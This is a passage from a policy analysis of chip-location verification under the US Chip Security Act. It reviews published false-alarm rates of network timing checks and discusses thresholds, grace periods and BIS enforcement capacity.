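The amendment would accept physical as well as digital methods, including on-site audits or inventories, declarations by approved operators, and ping-based verification through a trusted landmark. It would also accept any other method, or combination of methods, that the Secretary finds can show "with significant confidence" that a chip has not gone to a forbidden country.

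| Method | Place in the June 2026 text | What an isolated site must accept |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled connection window | Probably covered by ping-based verification | A brief connection |
| Landmark inside the site | Possibly covered by ping-based verification | A device on the premises |
| On-site audit | Listed | Visitors |
| Video inspection | Not listed, but possible under the final category | Cameras, and a way to get the footage out |
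| Random return of chips | Not listed, but possible under the final category | Hardware leaving the site |
| Operator's declaration | Listed | Paperwork, if the operator qualifies |

The Secretary could require different methods in different regions and from different companies. Regulations would also have to explain how the rules apply in countries with data localisation laws, which restrict where data may go, and offer flexibility where those laws require it. Both provisions would help sovereign data centres. The same text would allow a requirement to report chips whose location a check fails to confirm, and in November 2026 Congress was still considering whether to include the Act in the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

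### Would the checks weaken an isolated site?

Opponents of the bill argue that location checks could make secure sites less safe. TechNet objects that continuous location checks assume a permanent network connection, which secure sites often lack by design, and warns that security features without rigorous testing may give attackers new openings. In *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, the Center for Cybersecurity Policy suggests that attackers could use the mechanism to disrupt or disable the chips. Its concern about disabling chips comes partly from a Senate version that told officials to study ways of changing how illegally acquired chips work. Huizenga's text does not direct the government to require a kill switch, or any mechanism that would meaningfully undermine a chip's cybersecurity.

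The objection to a new connection is harder to answer. An air gap protects a cluster by leaving no path in, so even a narrow gateway that opens for an hour every three months gives an attacker a possible way in. O'Gara and colleagues list compatibility with air-gapped data centres as an open research question.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, points out in *The Chip Security Act* that air-gapped facilities can comply through audits and operators' declarations, without connecting to a network. The bill's wording supports this, which largely answers the claim that offline sites could not comply at all. But audits carry security risks of their own. Inspectors would see inside a secure building, and their list of serial numbers would reveal how much computing power a defence ministry has.

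The reply also depends on the Department of Commerce letting offline sites use those options. The amendment permits several methods, but the Secretary decides which ones the regulations require and from whom. If a rule required timing checks throughout a high-risk region, an air-gapped cluster there could not comply unless the rule included an exception. An owner planning such a cluster would want its export licence to state in advance that audits are enough.

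## How often did honest machines fail in tests?

Most licensed AI chips do have an internet connection, so their owners will want to know how often a timing check fails when nothing is wrong. In published tests, the figures range from 0.1% to 35%, but most of the tests used research computers, home computers or simulations instead of AI chips, and they did not all measure the same thing. Researchers usually report two error rates: false rejection, the share of honest machines that a test rejects, and false acceptance, the share of false claims that it accepts. Only false rejection leads to false alarms, but making a test more lenient to reduce it also increases false acceptance.

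### Client Presence Verification

*CPV*, by Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot, describes Client Presence Verification, a method for websites that need to know where their visitors are, such as gambling and video services. Three landmarks surround the place where a machine claims to be.

1. A landmark sends the machine a signed timestamp, and the machine forwards it to all three landmarks. The other two landmarks then do the same.
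2. The landmarks now know how long a message takes to get from each of them to each of the others through the machine. For each pair, they keep the faster direction. If the three times are 7, 8 and 9 ms, then a + b = 7, a + c = 8 and b + c = 9, so the one-way delays between the machine and the landmarks are 3, 4 and 5 ms.
3. The landmarks treat delays as lengths and form four triangles. The large one joins the three landmarks, and each of the small ones joins the machine to two of them.
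4. If the machine is inside the large triangle, the three small ones fill it exactly. If it is outside, their areas add up to more. The round passes if the excess is below a set tolerance.

The test accepts the machine if enough rounds pass. Congestion that slows every link equally does little harm, because the method only compares delays with one another. But if only the honest machine's connection is slow, the small triangles become too large and the machine seems to be outside.

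Abdou and colleagues tested the method in April 2013 on 80 computers in the United States and Canada that were part of PlanetLab, an internet research network. They drew 34 triangles, the smallest about the size of Maryland and the largest almost the size of Spain. For each triangle, all the other computers claimed to be at its centre. This gave 146 honest trials and 2,301 false claims. With only 80 computers, some must have been in more than one honest trial.

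| Honest trials counted | Rounds per trial | False rejection | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 146 | 10 | 35% | 3.9% |
| All 146 | 100 | 21% | 5.1% |
| All 146 | 600 | 13% | 7.3% |
| Only those well inside the triangle | 10 | 4.1% | 2.1% |
| Only those well inside the triangle | 100 | 2.0% | 1.1% |
| Only those well inside the triangle | 600 | 2.0% | 1.0% |

"Well inside" means that the machine's distance from the nearest side was at least a tenth of that side's length. Only 49 honest trials met this condition, and one of them failed, which gives the 2.0% rate. With so few trials, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 11%. Abdou and colleagues also chose each triangle's tolerance and pass mark to fit the same trials they scored, which makes the results look better than they would on new machines.

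The single failure among the 49 persisted when the number of rounds rose from 100 to 600, as it would with a lasting detour or a poor connection. A temporary queue would probably have cleared. Abdou and colleagues could not explain the exceptionally high delays they saw on three computers.

Honest machines also failed most of their rounds. Only 30% of the honest trials passed more than half of their rounds, and about half passed no more than a tenth. The method still worked because 90% of the false claims passed no rounds, which allowed a very low pass mark. A check based on a single round would have rejected most honest machines.

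Checking a chip's location is usually easier than determining whether a machine is inside an area the size of Maryland. A chip in Singapore is a long way from China, so its failure rate should be lower than the rates in these tests. A chip in Taipei is close to China, which makes it more like the machines near the edge of a triangle, where most of the failures occurred.

### Busy wireless networks and web servers

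The PlanetLab computers had wired connections. *Location Verification of Wireless Internet Clients* (Abdou, Matrawy and van Oorschot, 2016) examined how Wi-Fi would affect the results. The study reused the 2013 measurements and added delays to those of the honest machines, using three published mathematical models of Wi-Fi in which several devices constantly compete to transmit. It did not test real wireless machines.

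With all 49 honest machines on Wi-Fi and five devices on each network, the false rejection and false acceptance rates were each between about 1.8% and 4.5%, depending on the model. Error rates were higher on more crowded networks. With half the machines on Wi-Fi and 30 devices on each network, the two rates added up to about 36% after 60 rounds and 22% after 600 under the least favourable model. The share of honest machines that failed was lower than these totals, which include false acceptances.

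More rounds helped because the machine needed only some of its messages to get through quickly. But the number of rounds needed varied widely between delay models. For a network with five devices and a pass mark of 5% of rounds, the models gave 8, 35 and 440. AI chips in data centres have wired connections, so these figures matter mainly for a site that has fallen back on a wireless link. They also show how much a prediction can depend on the choice of delay model when nobody has measured the real delays.

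*Secure Client and Server Geolocation Over the Internet* (Abdou and van Oorschot, 2019) summarises a related test, Server Location Verification, which checks where a web server is and so is closer to the data-centre case. Pairs of landmarks time the server's replies and compare them with the delay between the landmarks to judge whether the server lies within the circle whose diameter joins them. In a pilot of about 200 trials on PlanetLab, half of them honest, the method accepted no false claims and rejected 2.4% of the true ones, or two or three servers. Abdou and van Oorschot thought that landmarks with enough bandwidth and processing power could lower the rate of false rejections.

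### Volunteers' computers and commercial proxies

A method that estimates a machine's location can place an honest machine in the wrong country, which is a worse mistake than failing to confirm a true claim. *How to Catch when Proxies Lie* (Weinberg, Cho and colleagues, 2018) measured this on 190 computers around the world. Forty belonged to volunteers and 150 to people the researchers paid 25 cents each. The owners reported their own locations, and a web page on each computer timed connections to RIPE Atlas devices. The researchers then used four methods to turn the delays into distances, and each method produced an area where the computer should be.

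Constraint-Based Geolocation, the oldest and simplest of the four methods, did best. For each landmark, it fits a straight line below all the past delays, so the circle is large enough for the fastest traffic recorded for that landmark. The area it predicted included the computer's reported location in 90% of cases and was less than 5,000 km from it in 97%. Two other methods, both more elaborate, missed about half of the computers. The fourth, Spotter, was more than 10,000 km off for half of them.

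Weinberg and colleagues reported how often the methods missed the true location, but not how often they excluded the true country. A miss of 5,000 km usually excludes the whole country, but a shorter one may not, so the simplest method excluded the true country for between roughly 3% and 10% of the computers. In a chip check, excluding the true country would be a contradicted result for an honest owner.

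The elaborate methods did badly partly because they assume that a slow reply came from far away. They draw a ring, or something similar, around each landmark instead of a circle, and rule out the middle. A congested link only enlarges a circle, but it can push a ring away from the chip's true position and make an honest owner appear to be lying. Any chip check that uses a fitted estimate should therefore not set a minimum distance.

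Weinberg and colleagues then changed the simplest method to stop the fitted speeds from falling implausibly low and to discard fitted circles that conflicted with the area allowed by the physical limit. The new version, CBG++, included the locations of all 190 computers. But they had designed the changes after seeing the earlier misses on the same computers. Even a perfect score on 190 new computers would be compatible with a miss rate of up to about 1.6%.

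Home computers are also a harsh test, because most of the participants used the web page under Windows, where timings were noisy, and the page sometimes measured two round trips instead of one, with no way to tell which. A landmark that times a chip's signed reply directly would avoid both problems. PlanetLab may be too easy a test, because academic networks tend to have better connections than most, as Weinberg and colleagues point out.

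The researchers then used CBG++ on 2,269 commercial proxy servers that seven companies advertised as being in particular countries. Timing alone left 995 (44%) uncertain because the estimated area covered both the advertised country and another one. Data centre lists and network records settled 353 of these cases. The final count was 989 credible claims, 642 uncertain and 638 false.

Nobody knows where those proxies really were, so the uncertain cases don't give a failure rate for honest machines, but they do set an upper limit on it. If the method never wrongly excludes a true country, every honest proxy must be among the 1,631 rated credible or uncertain, so at most 39% of the honest ones were rated uncertain. The researchers also had to time everything through the proxies from one computer in Frankfurt and subtract an estimate of the delay between that computer and each proxy, which adds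 errors that a chip check would not have. They were also trying to identify the country, which is harder than showing that a machine is outside China.

### Rented AI chips

Only Alpay and Alpay, whose tests on a machine in Sofia and an Nvidia B200 appear earlier, have published detailed timing results for AI chips at claimed locations. Using 167 public landmarks, they also placed a V100, an older Nvidia chip, within 270 km of its declared site, compared with 44 km for the B200. The V100 was farther from its nearest landmark, so its tightest circle had a radius of 298 km.

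Either result would be good enough for a chip in Kuala Lumpur, but 270 km would be too imprecise for one in Taipei.

As with the B200, the measurements ruled out all 11 false locations, but that doesn't show how often an honest chip would fail. The test accepted all three true claims, counting the machine in Sofia. A test that rejected half of all honest machines would still accept three in a row one time in eight. Alpay and Alpay measured each machine's location on only one occasion, during a short rental, so the results don't show whether the same machine would have passed a week later.

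One figure on failure comes from the Sofia test, where 18 of 48 landmarks produced no usable RTT. A scheme that relied on one landmark chosen at random from that list would have had no measurement in about 38% of attempts. The landmarks were public measuring devices, so a real scheme using servers that an agency maintained for the purpose should do better.

### Simulated 5G checks

Researchers can also choose a low error rate in advance when they set the time limit. Rajaraman and colleagues simulated a chip with a 5G radio built into its package, which answers a landmark through a private base station 300 metres away. They ran 20 simulated cells with 1,000 checks each. On a network set up for short delays, the fastest honest reply took 3.11 ms. They set the time limit at 5.72 ms, the 99.9th percentile, so 999 in 1,000 honest replies meet it. Their main result is the gap between these two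 times, which they report as 2.60 ms. On an ordinary 5G network the gap was 39.28 ms.

The spread measures how much extra delay a dishonest owner could hide, not the rate of false alarms. A spread of 2.60 ms corresponds to 260 km. On both networks, 0.1% of honest replies failed because Rajaraman and colleagues set each network's limit to produce that rate. They calculated the limits from the same 20,000 replies that they then tested against them.

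Even such a small rate matters if one failure is enough for a penalty. Rajaraman and colleagues tried a rule that permanently locks a chip the first time it fails. Within 1,000 checks, the rule locked 11 of the 20 honest chips on the faster network and 9 of 20 on the ordinary one. Simple arithmetic predicts about as many, since a chip with a 0.1% chance of failing each check has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000:

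1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

They then replaced the lock with a rule that flags a chip only after 9 failures in its last 1,000 checks. No honest chip failed more than 4 times, so the rule flagged none of them. If failures are independent, it should flag an honest chip about once in a million 1,000-check periods. But a real outage causes many failures in a row. If missing replies count as failures and checks run every hour, a nine-hour base station outage would cause the rule to flag every honest chip at the site.

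The simulation had one chip per cell and no outages or other traffic, and the radio is still a proposal. Rajaraman and colleagues acknowledge that twenty runs "cannot validate an operational false-alarm rate".

### Mistaken identity

An honest chip can also fail because the checker doesn't recognise it. This is rare when the chip signs with a secret key, unless something breaks, because a signature either matches the key or doesn't. But an attacker with physical access to a chip might extract its key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) propose recognising the chip by tiny manufacturing differences. Their program makes the chip's many processors race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they succeed differs from chip to chip. Before the sale, the manufacturer records each chip's results for many random starting numbers. The landmark later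 sends one of those numbers and compares the chip's answer with the recorded one.

Tee and Happel tested 24 rented Nvidia H200 chips with 480 runs in total. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, so 1.2% of honest attempts matched a different chip. When each chip ran the program twice and the checker used the better match, accuracy was 100%, although a true error rate of up to 1.5% would still fit the data. Chips should be harder to tell apart in a data centre with thousands of them. Tee and Happel have not yet tested whether shipping, a restart or a change in temperature alters a chip's fingerprint, which could make an honest chip unrecognisable.

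Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, which would add 290,000 km to the distance bound if the landmark timed the whole exchange. Tee and Happel instead compare the total time with the time they expect the program to need. That works only if the running time is very steady, because a variation of 1% is 29 ms, which corresponds to 2,900 km. If a chip ran slightly slowly on a hot day, the check could fail to confirm its location even with a perfect network.

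### The results on one scale

To compare the studies, the table below estimates the share of checks on honest machines that would end unconfirmed. It counts a false rejection as unconfirmed, since a slow reply doesn't show that a machine is elsewhere. It includes the test of 450 devices in the United States by Sheng and colleagues, described in the section on failing landmarks. It leaves out the 190 home computers, because their reported errors were mostly wrong locations rather than unconfirmed ones, and the fingerprints, because they concern identity.

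| Test | Honest trials or machines | Share unconfirmed | Main weakness as a guide to AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client Presence Verification, well inside the triangle | 49 | 2% after 600 rounds, 4% after 10 | One or two failures, on research computers in 2013 |
| Client Presence Verification, all positions | 146 | 13% after 600 rounds, 35% after 10 | Asks for more precision than most chips need |
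| The same, on Wi-Fi with four competing devices | 49 | 4% | Delays come from a model |
| Server Location Verification | About 100 | 2.4% | Two or three failures |
| Sheng and colleagues, uncertainty under 1,000 km | 450 | 5% with 450 landmarks, 20% with 22 | Many slower connections |
| Commercial proxies | At most 1,631 | At most 39% | True locations unknown |
| Rented AI chips | 3 | 0% | Far too few machines |
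| Simulated 5G | 20 | 0.1% of replies | Set in advance |

Much of the variation comes from differences in what each test checked. The failure rate rises when the permitted area is small, when the machine is near the edge of that area, and when there are few landmarks or few rounds. In tests, machines in favourable positions failed 2% to 5% of the time. The rate on an ordinary day is probably lower for a data centre with a nearby landmark and a wide delay margin, but this is a guess based on computers that were not AI chips.

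These percentages also don't show how long each failure lasts. A rate of 2% could mean that one site in fifty always fails, or that every site fails one day in fifty. The first problem requires a closer landmark, while the second goes away after a day. The PlanetLab results suggest that failures tend to persist at particular machines. The 5G simulation assumes they don't, since it models nothing that lasts longer than a single reply.

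### No long trial on real chips

Nobody appears to have published a long-run trial of timing checks on a real fleet of AI chips that covers different seasons, outages and regions. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as high but class it as novel, and they give no error rate for the H100 prototype. In 2025, O'Gara and colleagues listed open questions that included how accurate the checks can be in and around the restricted countries, and whether they can work for millions of chips.

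Nvidia has the best opportunity to find out how often honest machines fail, through its Fleet Intelligence software. It demonstrated the location feature privately before its release, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. That article and The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips* both compare the feature's accuracy with that of other internet-based services. This is a loose standard, since Weinberg and colleagues call the databases that match internet addresses to places notorious for their errors. Nvidia does not seem to have published how often the software gets an honest customer's location wrong.

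No study has measured failure rates for a large group of machines in Southeast Asia, where diversion is a bigger concern than in the regions tested most. Abdou and colleagues ran their tests in the United States and Canada, and Sheng and colleagues ran theirs only in the United States. Most of the 190 home computers were in Europe and North America.

A trial's length matters as much as its location. If failures were independent, 3,000 checks in a row without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. An agency that checks 50 sites daily would reach 3,000 checks in two months. But suppose a cable breaks in the third month and leaves all 50 sites unconfirmed for 60 days. Over the whole year, 3,000 of 18,250 checks, or 16%, would have failed, while a trial that stopped after two months would have recorded no failures.

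Part of the gap could be filled without any chips. Weinberg and colleagues note that the server-grade RIPE Atlas stations ping one another continuously and upload the results to a public database. A researcher could treat each station as a stand-in for a chip, use its neighbours as landmarks, and count how many days a year the station's location would have gone unconfirmed and how long each lapse would have lasted. The results would include the effects of real cable cuts and route changes, but not signing delays, firewalls or expired certificates. Data would be sparsest in Africa, where Weinberg and colleagues found only a few stations.

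## How often should chips be checked, and how much delay should be tolerated?

No long trial exists, so whoever runs a timing check will have to base its rules on assumed failure rates. The four most important settings are the RTT threshold (the longest round-trip time that still confirms a chip's location), the number of pings in each check, the interval between checks, and the grace period.

| Setting | Change that reduces false alarms | Effect on how long a diverted chip goes unnoticed |
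|---|---|---|
| RTT threshold | Raise it | None up to a limit that depends on the site. Above that limit, the check may never notice the chip |
| Pings per check | Send more, spread over several hours | None if the threshold is below that limit |
| Interval between checks | Shorten it, if the grace period is a fixed number of days | Almost none |
| Grace period | Lengthen it | Longer by the same amount |

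The grace period is the only setting where every gain for honest owners costs the agency time.

### The slowest reply to accept

Geography limits how high a landmark's threshold can be set. A reply that reaches Singapore in under 20 ms can't have come from China through fibre, and neither can one that reaches Taipei in under 2 ms. Relaying the reply through a permitted country doesn't change this, because it still has to cover the distance. Above those limits, each extra millisecond lets in replies, direct or relayed, from up to 100 km farther away.

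Rajaraman and colleagues measured the effect in their 5G simulations by adding fibre between the chip and its base station. They kept the thresholds at which 0.1% of honest replies failed, 5.72 ms on the fast network and 56.40 ms on the ordinary one.

| Extra distance | Replies rejected on the fast network | Replies rejected on the ordinary network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 250 km | 98.8% | 0.1% |
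| 1,000 km | 100% | 0.4% |
| 2,000 km | 100% | 100% |

Both thresholds work equally well for honest owners, but the looser one accepts nearly every reply from a chip 1,000 km too far away. For a site with a poor connection, a nearer landmark or a private line is therefore a better fix than a higher threshold.

A threshold that is slightly too loose also makes extra pings risky. On the fast network, 1.2% of replies passed despite an extra 250 km. A check that kept the fastest of 20 such replies would pass the chip 21% of the time if each reply had an independent chance:

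1 − 0.988²⁰ ≈ 0.21

If the threshold is below the physical limit, no number of pings can produce a pass from the forbidden country.

### One threshold everywhere, or one for each site?

A single worldwide threshold would be simple to write into a regulation, but no value suits both Singapore and Taipei.

| Threshold used everywhere | Chip in Singapore, usual RTT 1 ms | Chip in Kuala Lumpur, at least 3 ms from the Singapore landmark | Landmark in Taipei |
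|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | Passes with 1 ms to spare | Never passes | Rules out China |
| 10 ms | Passes with 9 ms to spare | Has up to 7 ms to spare | Could accept a reply from Shanghai |
| 20 ms | Passes with 19 ms to spare | Has up to 17 ms to spare | Could accept a reply from Beijing |

If each site has its own threshold, Singapore keeps its 20 ms and Taipei keeps its 2 ms. Huizenga's amendment would allow this because it permits different methods in different regions.

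Site-specific thresholds still leave the Taipei chip with less protection against false alarms. If its usual RTT is 1 ms, a queue that adds 2 ms makes it fail, while a chip in Singapore would pass easily with the same delay. The agency could compensate by spreading more pings over the day in Taipei, because one fast reply is enough to pass.

*AI compute governance verifying AI chip location*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, calculates how much delay a location check from Seoul could tolerate. China is 390 km away across the Yellow Sea, so a reply must arrive within 3.9 ms to rule out a chip there. But the median RTT between Microsoft's two South Korean cloud regions, in Seoul and Busan, was 10 ms over a 30-day period, which only places a chip within 1,000 km. A typical reply from Busan would therefore be too slow for a landmark in Seoul to confirm that a chip there was outside China.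 A landmark in Busan could allow about 6 ms, because China is farther away.

The limits also depend on which countries are forbidden. Huizenga's amendment covers every country under a US arms embargo, plus any that the Secretary adds. The embargoed countries include Myanmar, whose southern tip is about 1,100 km from Singapore. If the check had to rule out Myanmar as well as China, the Singapore threshold would drop from 20 ms to 11 ms. The rerouted Johor site would then be right at the limit if its traffic passed through Jakarta in only one direction.

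North Korea is also under embargo, and its border is 38 km from Seoul, according to the same LessWrong post. A landmark in Seoul would need a reply within 0.38 ms, which leaves almost no time for the chip to sign or the network to carry the message. An exception to the rule for North Korea might be reasonable. IAPS considers it extremely unlikely that a chip there could answer a landmark in Osaka in under 5 ms, because the country has so few internet links, and expects such traffic to look odd in other ways.

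A threshold for each site also makes it easier to guard against signals that travel faster than light in fibre. At 150 km per millisecond, the limit in Singapore falls to about 13 ms, which a chip with a usual RTT of 1 ms would still meet easily. The limit in Taipei falls to 1.3 ms, which leaves the same chip 0.3 ms to spare. The agency could apply the stricter speed wherever the margin is wide, with little effect on honest owners.

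IAPS also suggests comparing a chip's reply time with its own history, since a sudden change may mean that someone has moved it. Such a change is a much weaker reason for an alarm than a reply that exceeds a limit based on distance. A chip in Singapore that slowed from 1 ms to 5 ms would stand out, but a 5 ms reply still rules out China. A limit set from past replies also depends on measurements that the owner can influence, while a limit based on distance needs only a map. Rajaraman and colleagues describe calibrating a threshold without interference from the chip's owner as an open question.

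### How often to check

The main proposals don't specify how often chips should be checked. IAPS says owners would need to allow "regular" communication with landmarks. Avellar and Grunewald describe timing checks as a continuous first line of detection, but in their list of steps, BIS periodically asks exporters or users to start a check. If a person has to act on a request, the grace period must also allow for unread emails and public holidays.

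Daily location checks would fit Nvidia's existing software, which tests each chip's integrity once a day. But if neoclouds use the software mainly for BIS audits, an auditor may need a chip's location only on the day of the audit, which would leave chips unchecked for the rest of the year.

The effect of the checking interval depends on how the rules define the grace period. If three failed checks in a row trigger an alarm, hourly checks turn any three-hour outage into an alarm. The AWS failure in October 2025 lasted much longer than that, so it would have triggered one for a chip that depended on AWS. With checks every three months, the same rule would leave a diverted chip unnoticed for up to nine months.

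A grace period measured in days since a chip's location was last confirmed avoids both problems. A diverted chip then triggers an alarm when the period ends, however often it is checked. More frequent checks give a chip that is still in its approved location more chances to pass before then. A 14-day period allows 14 daily checks but only two weekly ones.

The time of day also matters, because a check at eight o'clock every evening could run into the same congested link for two weeks. Rajaraman and colleagues send their challenges at random times, partly so that the measurements cover every stage of the network's cycle. Randomly varying the time of checks by hours would do the same for daily congestion.

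Frequent checks are most justified at sites close to a forbidden country. In the 5G simulations, the rule that flagged a chip after 9 failures in its last 1,000 checks caught all 20 chips that had an extra 100 km of fibre, but it took a median of 374 checks, which is about 16 days at one check an hour and more than a year at one a day. With an extra 300 km, the rule caught every chip within nine checks.

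### How many failed days before an alarm?

Suppose an agency checks 500 sites once a day, and each site has a 1% chance of a temporary failure on any given day. The numbers are only illustrative, but they give 1,825 failed site-days a year:

500 × 365 × 0.01 = 1,825

An agency that treated every failed day as an alarm would have five a day. If it waited for three failed days in a row, it would have about one every five years:

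500 × 365 × 0.01³ ≈ 0.2 a year

A diverted chip would then go unnoticed for up to three days instead of one, a small drawback compared with removing nearly all the alarms. But the second calculation assumes that failing today does not make a site more likely to fail tomorrow. The PlanetLab tests in the previous section suggest otherwise, since failures tended to recur on particular machines.

Suppose instead that a site that fails one day has a 50% chance of failing the next, and that 1% of site-days still fail overall. The 1,825 failed days then form about 912 runs of consecutive failures, averaging two days each. A quarter of these runs last at least three days, so the three-day rule gives about 228 alarms a year, over a thousand times as many as before.

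A shared fault is even worse, such as a broken cable that leaves 20 of the sites unconfirmed for ten days. The table counts each unbroken run of failures as one alarm.

| Failed days before an alarm | Alarms a year if failures are independent | Alarms a year if half of failures continue the next day | Alarms from the ten-day cable fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 1,800 | 912 | 20 |
| 2 | 18 | 456 | 20 |
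| 3 | 0.2 | 228 | 20 |
| 7 | Almost none | 14 | 20 |
| 14 | Almost none | 0.1 | 0 |

The cable fault adds only 200 failed site-days, or 11%, to the year's total, but under the three-day rule it causes about a hundred times as many alarms as a year of independent failures. Checking again the next day prevents most alarms from independent failures because the cause has usually gone by then. It can't prevent alarms from a shared fault that lasts longer than the grace period. To avoid those, the agency needs either a longer grace period or outside information about the fault.

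In this example, 14 days would be long enough. A grace period that outlasted every cable fault would have to be much longer, because some repairs in the Red Sea took five or six months.

How much delay an agency should tolerate depends partly on how well it would do without timing checks. Rajaraman and colleagues describe an August 2025 case in which US prosecutors charged two people over alleged shipments to China between October 2022 and July 2025. In that case and others, investigators reconstructed the route from shipping and payment records months or years later. A 14-day delay is short by comparison, and is less than 1% of the life of a chip that works for five years.

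But while the agency waits, whoever diverted the chip can keep shipping others. Rajaraman and colleagues cite a Financial Times report that Nvidia chips worth about $1 billion reached restricted destinations in the three months to July 2025. At that rate, two weeks' shipments are worth about $150 million. This is a reason for a grace period of weeks rather than months, and for dealing with long cable faults another way.

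### Stopping the clock during an outage

The agency could keep a short grace period and pause it for sites affected by a known fault. In the example, the 20 sites would raise no alarms during the ten-day fault, even under the three-day rule. The clock would restart when the network recovered. A chip moved during the fault could therefore go undetected for up to 13 days, the ten days of the fault plus the three-day grace period.

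The pause should be based on measurements from machines that the chip's owner does not control. The agency's own test machines and public RIPE Atlas stations near the site could supply some of these. The LessWrong post suggests querying other addresses on the chip's network, or nearby ones, to learn what delay is normal there.

The agency should decide on pauses site by site, using evidence from each site's own network, and end each pause when the neighbouring machines recover. Most of the measured paths kept their speed after the Baltic cable cuts, so a country-wide pause would also excuse many sites that had no problem, and their owners could move chips without triggering an alarm.

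Some pauses would still last for months, and the agency would need other evidence before they end. Avellar and Grunewald suggest video walkthroughs when other checks raise concerns. The agency could ask for one after a pause of, say, 30 days, or earlier if the site has a second landmark that should be working.

Outage data can't explain a fault inside a single data centre. If someone changes a firewall rule or forgets to renew a certificate, the chips stop responding while neighbouring sites work normally. The best protection is to tell the owner on the first day that checks fail. Most such faults take hours to fix once noticed, but an owner who first hears of the problem when the grace period ends has had no real chance to fix it.

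The bill now makes some allowance for this. Under Huizenga's amendment, any rule that required reports of unconfirmed chips would have to take into account a "reasonable time" for people to verify or repair the mechanism. The Department of Commerce would set the length of what is in effect a grace period within a year of the bill becoming law.

An earlier draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025), had no grace period for repairs. It required licence holders to report promptly if they obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place or that someone had tampered with it. A slow reply alone would hardly have counted as credible information, so the newer text covers many more harmless failures and depends much more on the length of its grace period.

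Nobody has the data to set a good limit on how long a chip may stay silent. According to Newsroom America, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could carry them out. The two claims are compatible if "untested" refers to the rules rather than the software, since making a chip answer pings is much easier than determining how many days of silence are normal. The amendment would have the Secretary assess possible improvements two years after the bill became law and annually for the next three years, by which time there might be real failure records to use.

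### Looking at the network before raising an alarm

IAPS proposes several steps between a bad reading and a formal investigation.

1. Repeat the measurement over hours or days. A reply slower than a set maximum could trigger a new check instead of an alarm.
2. Trace the path that the messages take and look up the names of the routers in the internet's directory, the Domain Name System. Router names often contain a city code, so the list may show that the traffic went through Tokyo.
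3. Compare the result with databases of how networks connect to one another, to see whether such a path is normal.
4. Ask the internet providers and the chip's owner about recent changes.

The order suits an agency with few staff, since software can do most of the work before anyone has to make a phone call. Alpay and Alpay could not use timing to rule out Reykjavik as the location of their machine in Sofia, but they ruled it out with evidence from network records about its hosting site and the network it belonged to.

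Evidence such as router names is easier to fake than a fast reply. The 2024 IAPS paper describes methods based on internet addresses and directory records as insecure against capable opponents. An agency could use these methods to decide which unconfirmed sites to look at first, but it should not treat a site as confirmed just because the router names look right.

The LessWrong post proposes another way to separate network delay from distance. The landmark sends an ordinary ping to the chip's internet address, then a challenge that the chip has to sign, and subtracts the first RTT from the second. The difference should be about the time the chip needs to sign, which the manufacturer can measure in advance. Congestion and detours slow both messages, so their effects largely cancel out. At the Johor site, whose traffic had moved to a route through Tokyo, both round trips would take about 108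 ms and the difference would stay small.

The result shows only that the chip is close to whatever machine answered the ping, not where that machine is, so it can't replace the distance bound. The post also says that an owner could distort the ordinary pings, and suggests comparing them with those of neighbouring machines. Two messages sent a moment apart may also face different queuing delays. Within those limits, a small difference would support an owner's claim that the network was at fault, and a large one would be a reason to investigate sooner.

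### Every chip or a sample?

All the chips in a building usually share the same connection to a landmark. If a network detour makes one chip in a building of 10,000 fail the check, the rest will probably fail too. Testing them all therefore reveals little more about the network, but it does show whether any chips are missing.

A random daily sample finds missing chips more slowly. If the agency checked a new sample of 59 chips each day, the same number the inspectors use, it would need about five days for a 95% chance of detecting that 1% of a site's chips are missing, and about seven weeks if 10 chips out of 10,000 are missing. This assumes that the chips themselves sign and that the agency picks serial numbers the owner can't predict.

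Limiting network traffic is a weak reason to sample, because even a large site would receive only a few pings a second if the landmarks spread them over the day. Sampling makes more sense at an isolated site that connects only briefly, or where the owner has to start each check by hand.

Broken chips are a bigger problem for a scheme that tests every chip. About 45 chips fail each year at a site with 10,000. If repairs took four weeks, each failure would outlast a 14-day grace period and trigger an alarm. Across 500 such sites, that would be about 22,500 alarms a year, even if the networks never failed.

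Allowing each site a set number of silent chips would remove most of these false alarms. With three or four chips under repair on an average day, a site would almost never have more than 15 silent chips by chance, unless a faulty batch broke down at once. The agency could raise an alarm only above 15 and check smaller numbers of silent chips against the owner's repair records. An owner could then remove about a dozen chips without triggering the timing alarm, though the agency might still detect this from the repair records.

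The agency should also count a network failure once per site. If a cable cut stops 10,000 chips in one building from responding, 10,000 separate alarms would make other problems that day hard to spot. IAPS expects that regulators would rather monitor groups of chips, such as all those one customer bought or one company shipped, than individual chips. Monitoring these groups could also reveal diversion that a count for each site would miss. If a reseller supplied 200 chips to each of ten data centres and all 2,000 stop responding while other chips in the same racks keep responding, a cable fault can't be the cause.

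## How many alarms could an enforcement agency handle?

Counting failures by site and by shipment removes most duplicate alarms, but someone still has to investigate each of the rest. For chips exported from the United States, that job would fall mostly to the enforcement unit of BIS, which already has more work than it can do. Whether a timing check helps the unit depends on how many of the alarms are real and how much staff time it takes to clear the others.

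### What BIS has to work with

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, asked Congress in July 2026 to more than double the enforcement unit. In his testimony, *FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler 2026), he said officials had "more cases and leads than they can handle", and more than their counterparts at similar agencies. The table gives the figures from that testimony and the whole agency's budget from Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027*.

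| | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for fiscal 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Budget of all of BIS | $235 million | $450 million |
| Budget of the enforcement unit | $122 million | $301 million |
| Positions in the enforcement unit | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials posted abroad | 25 | 65 |

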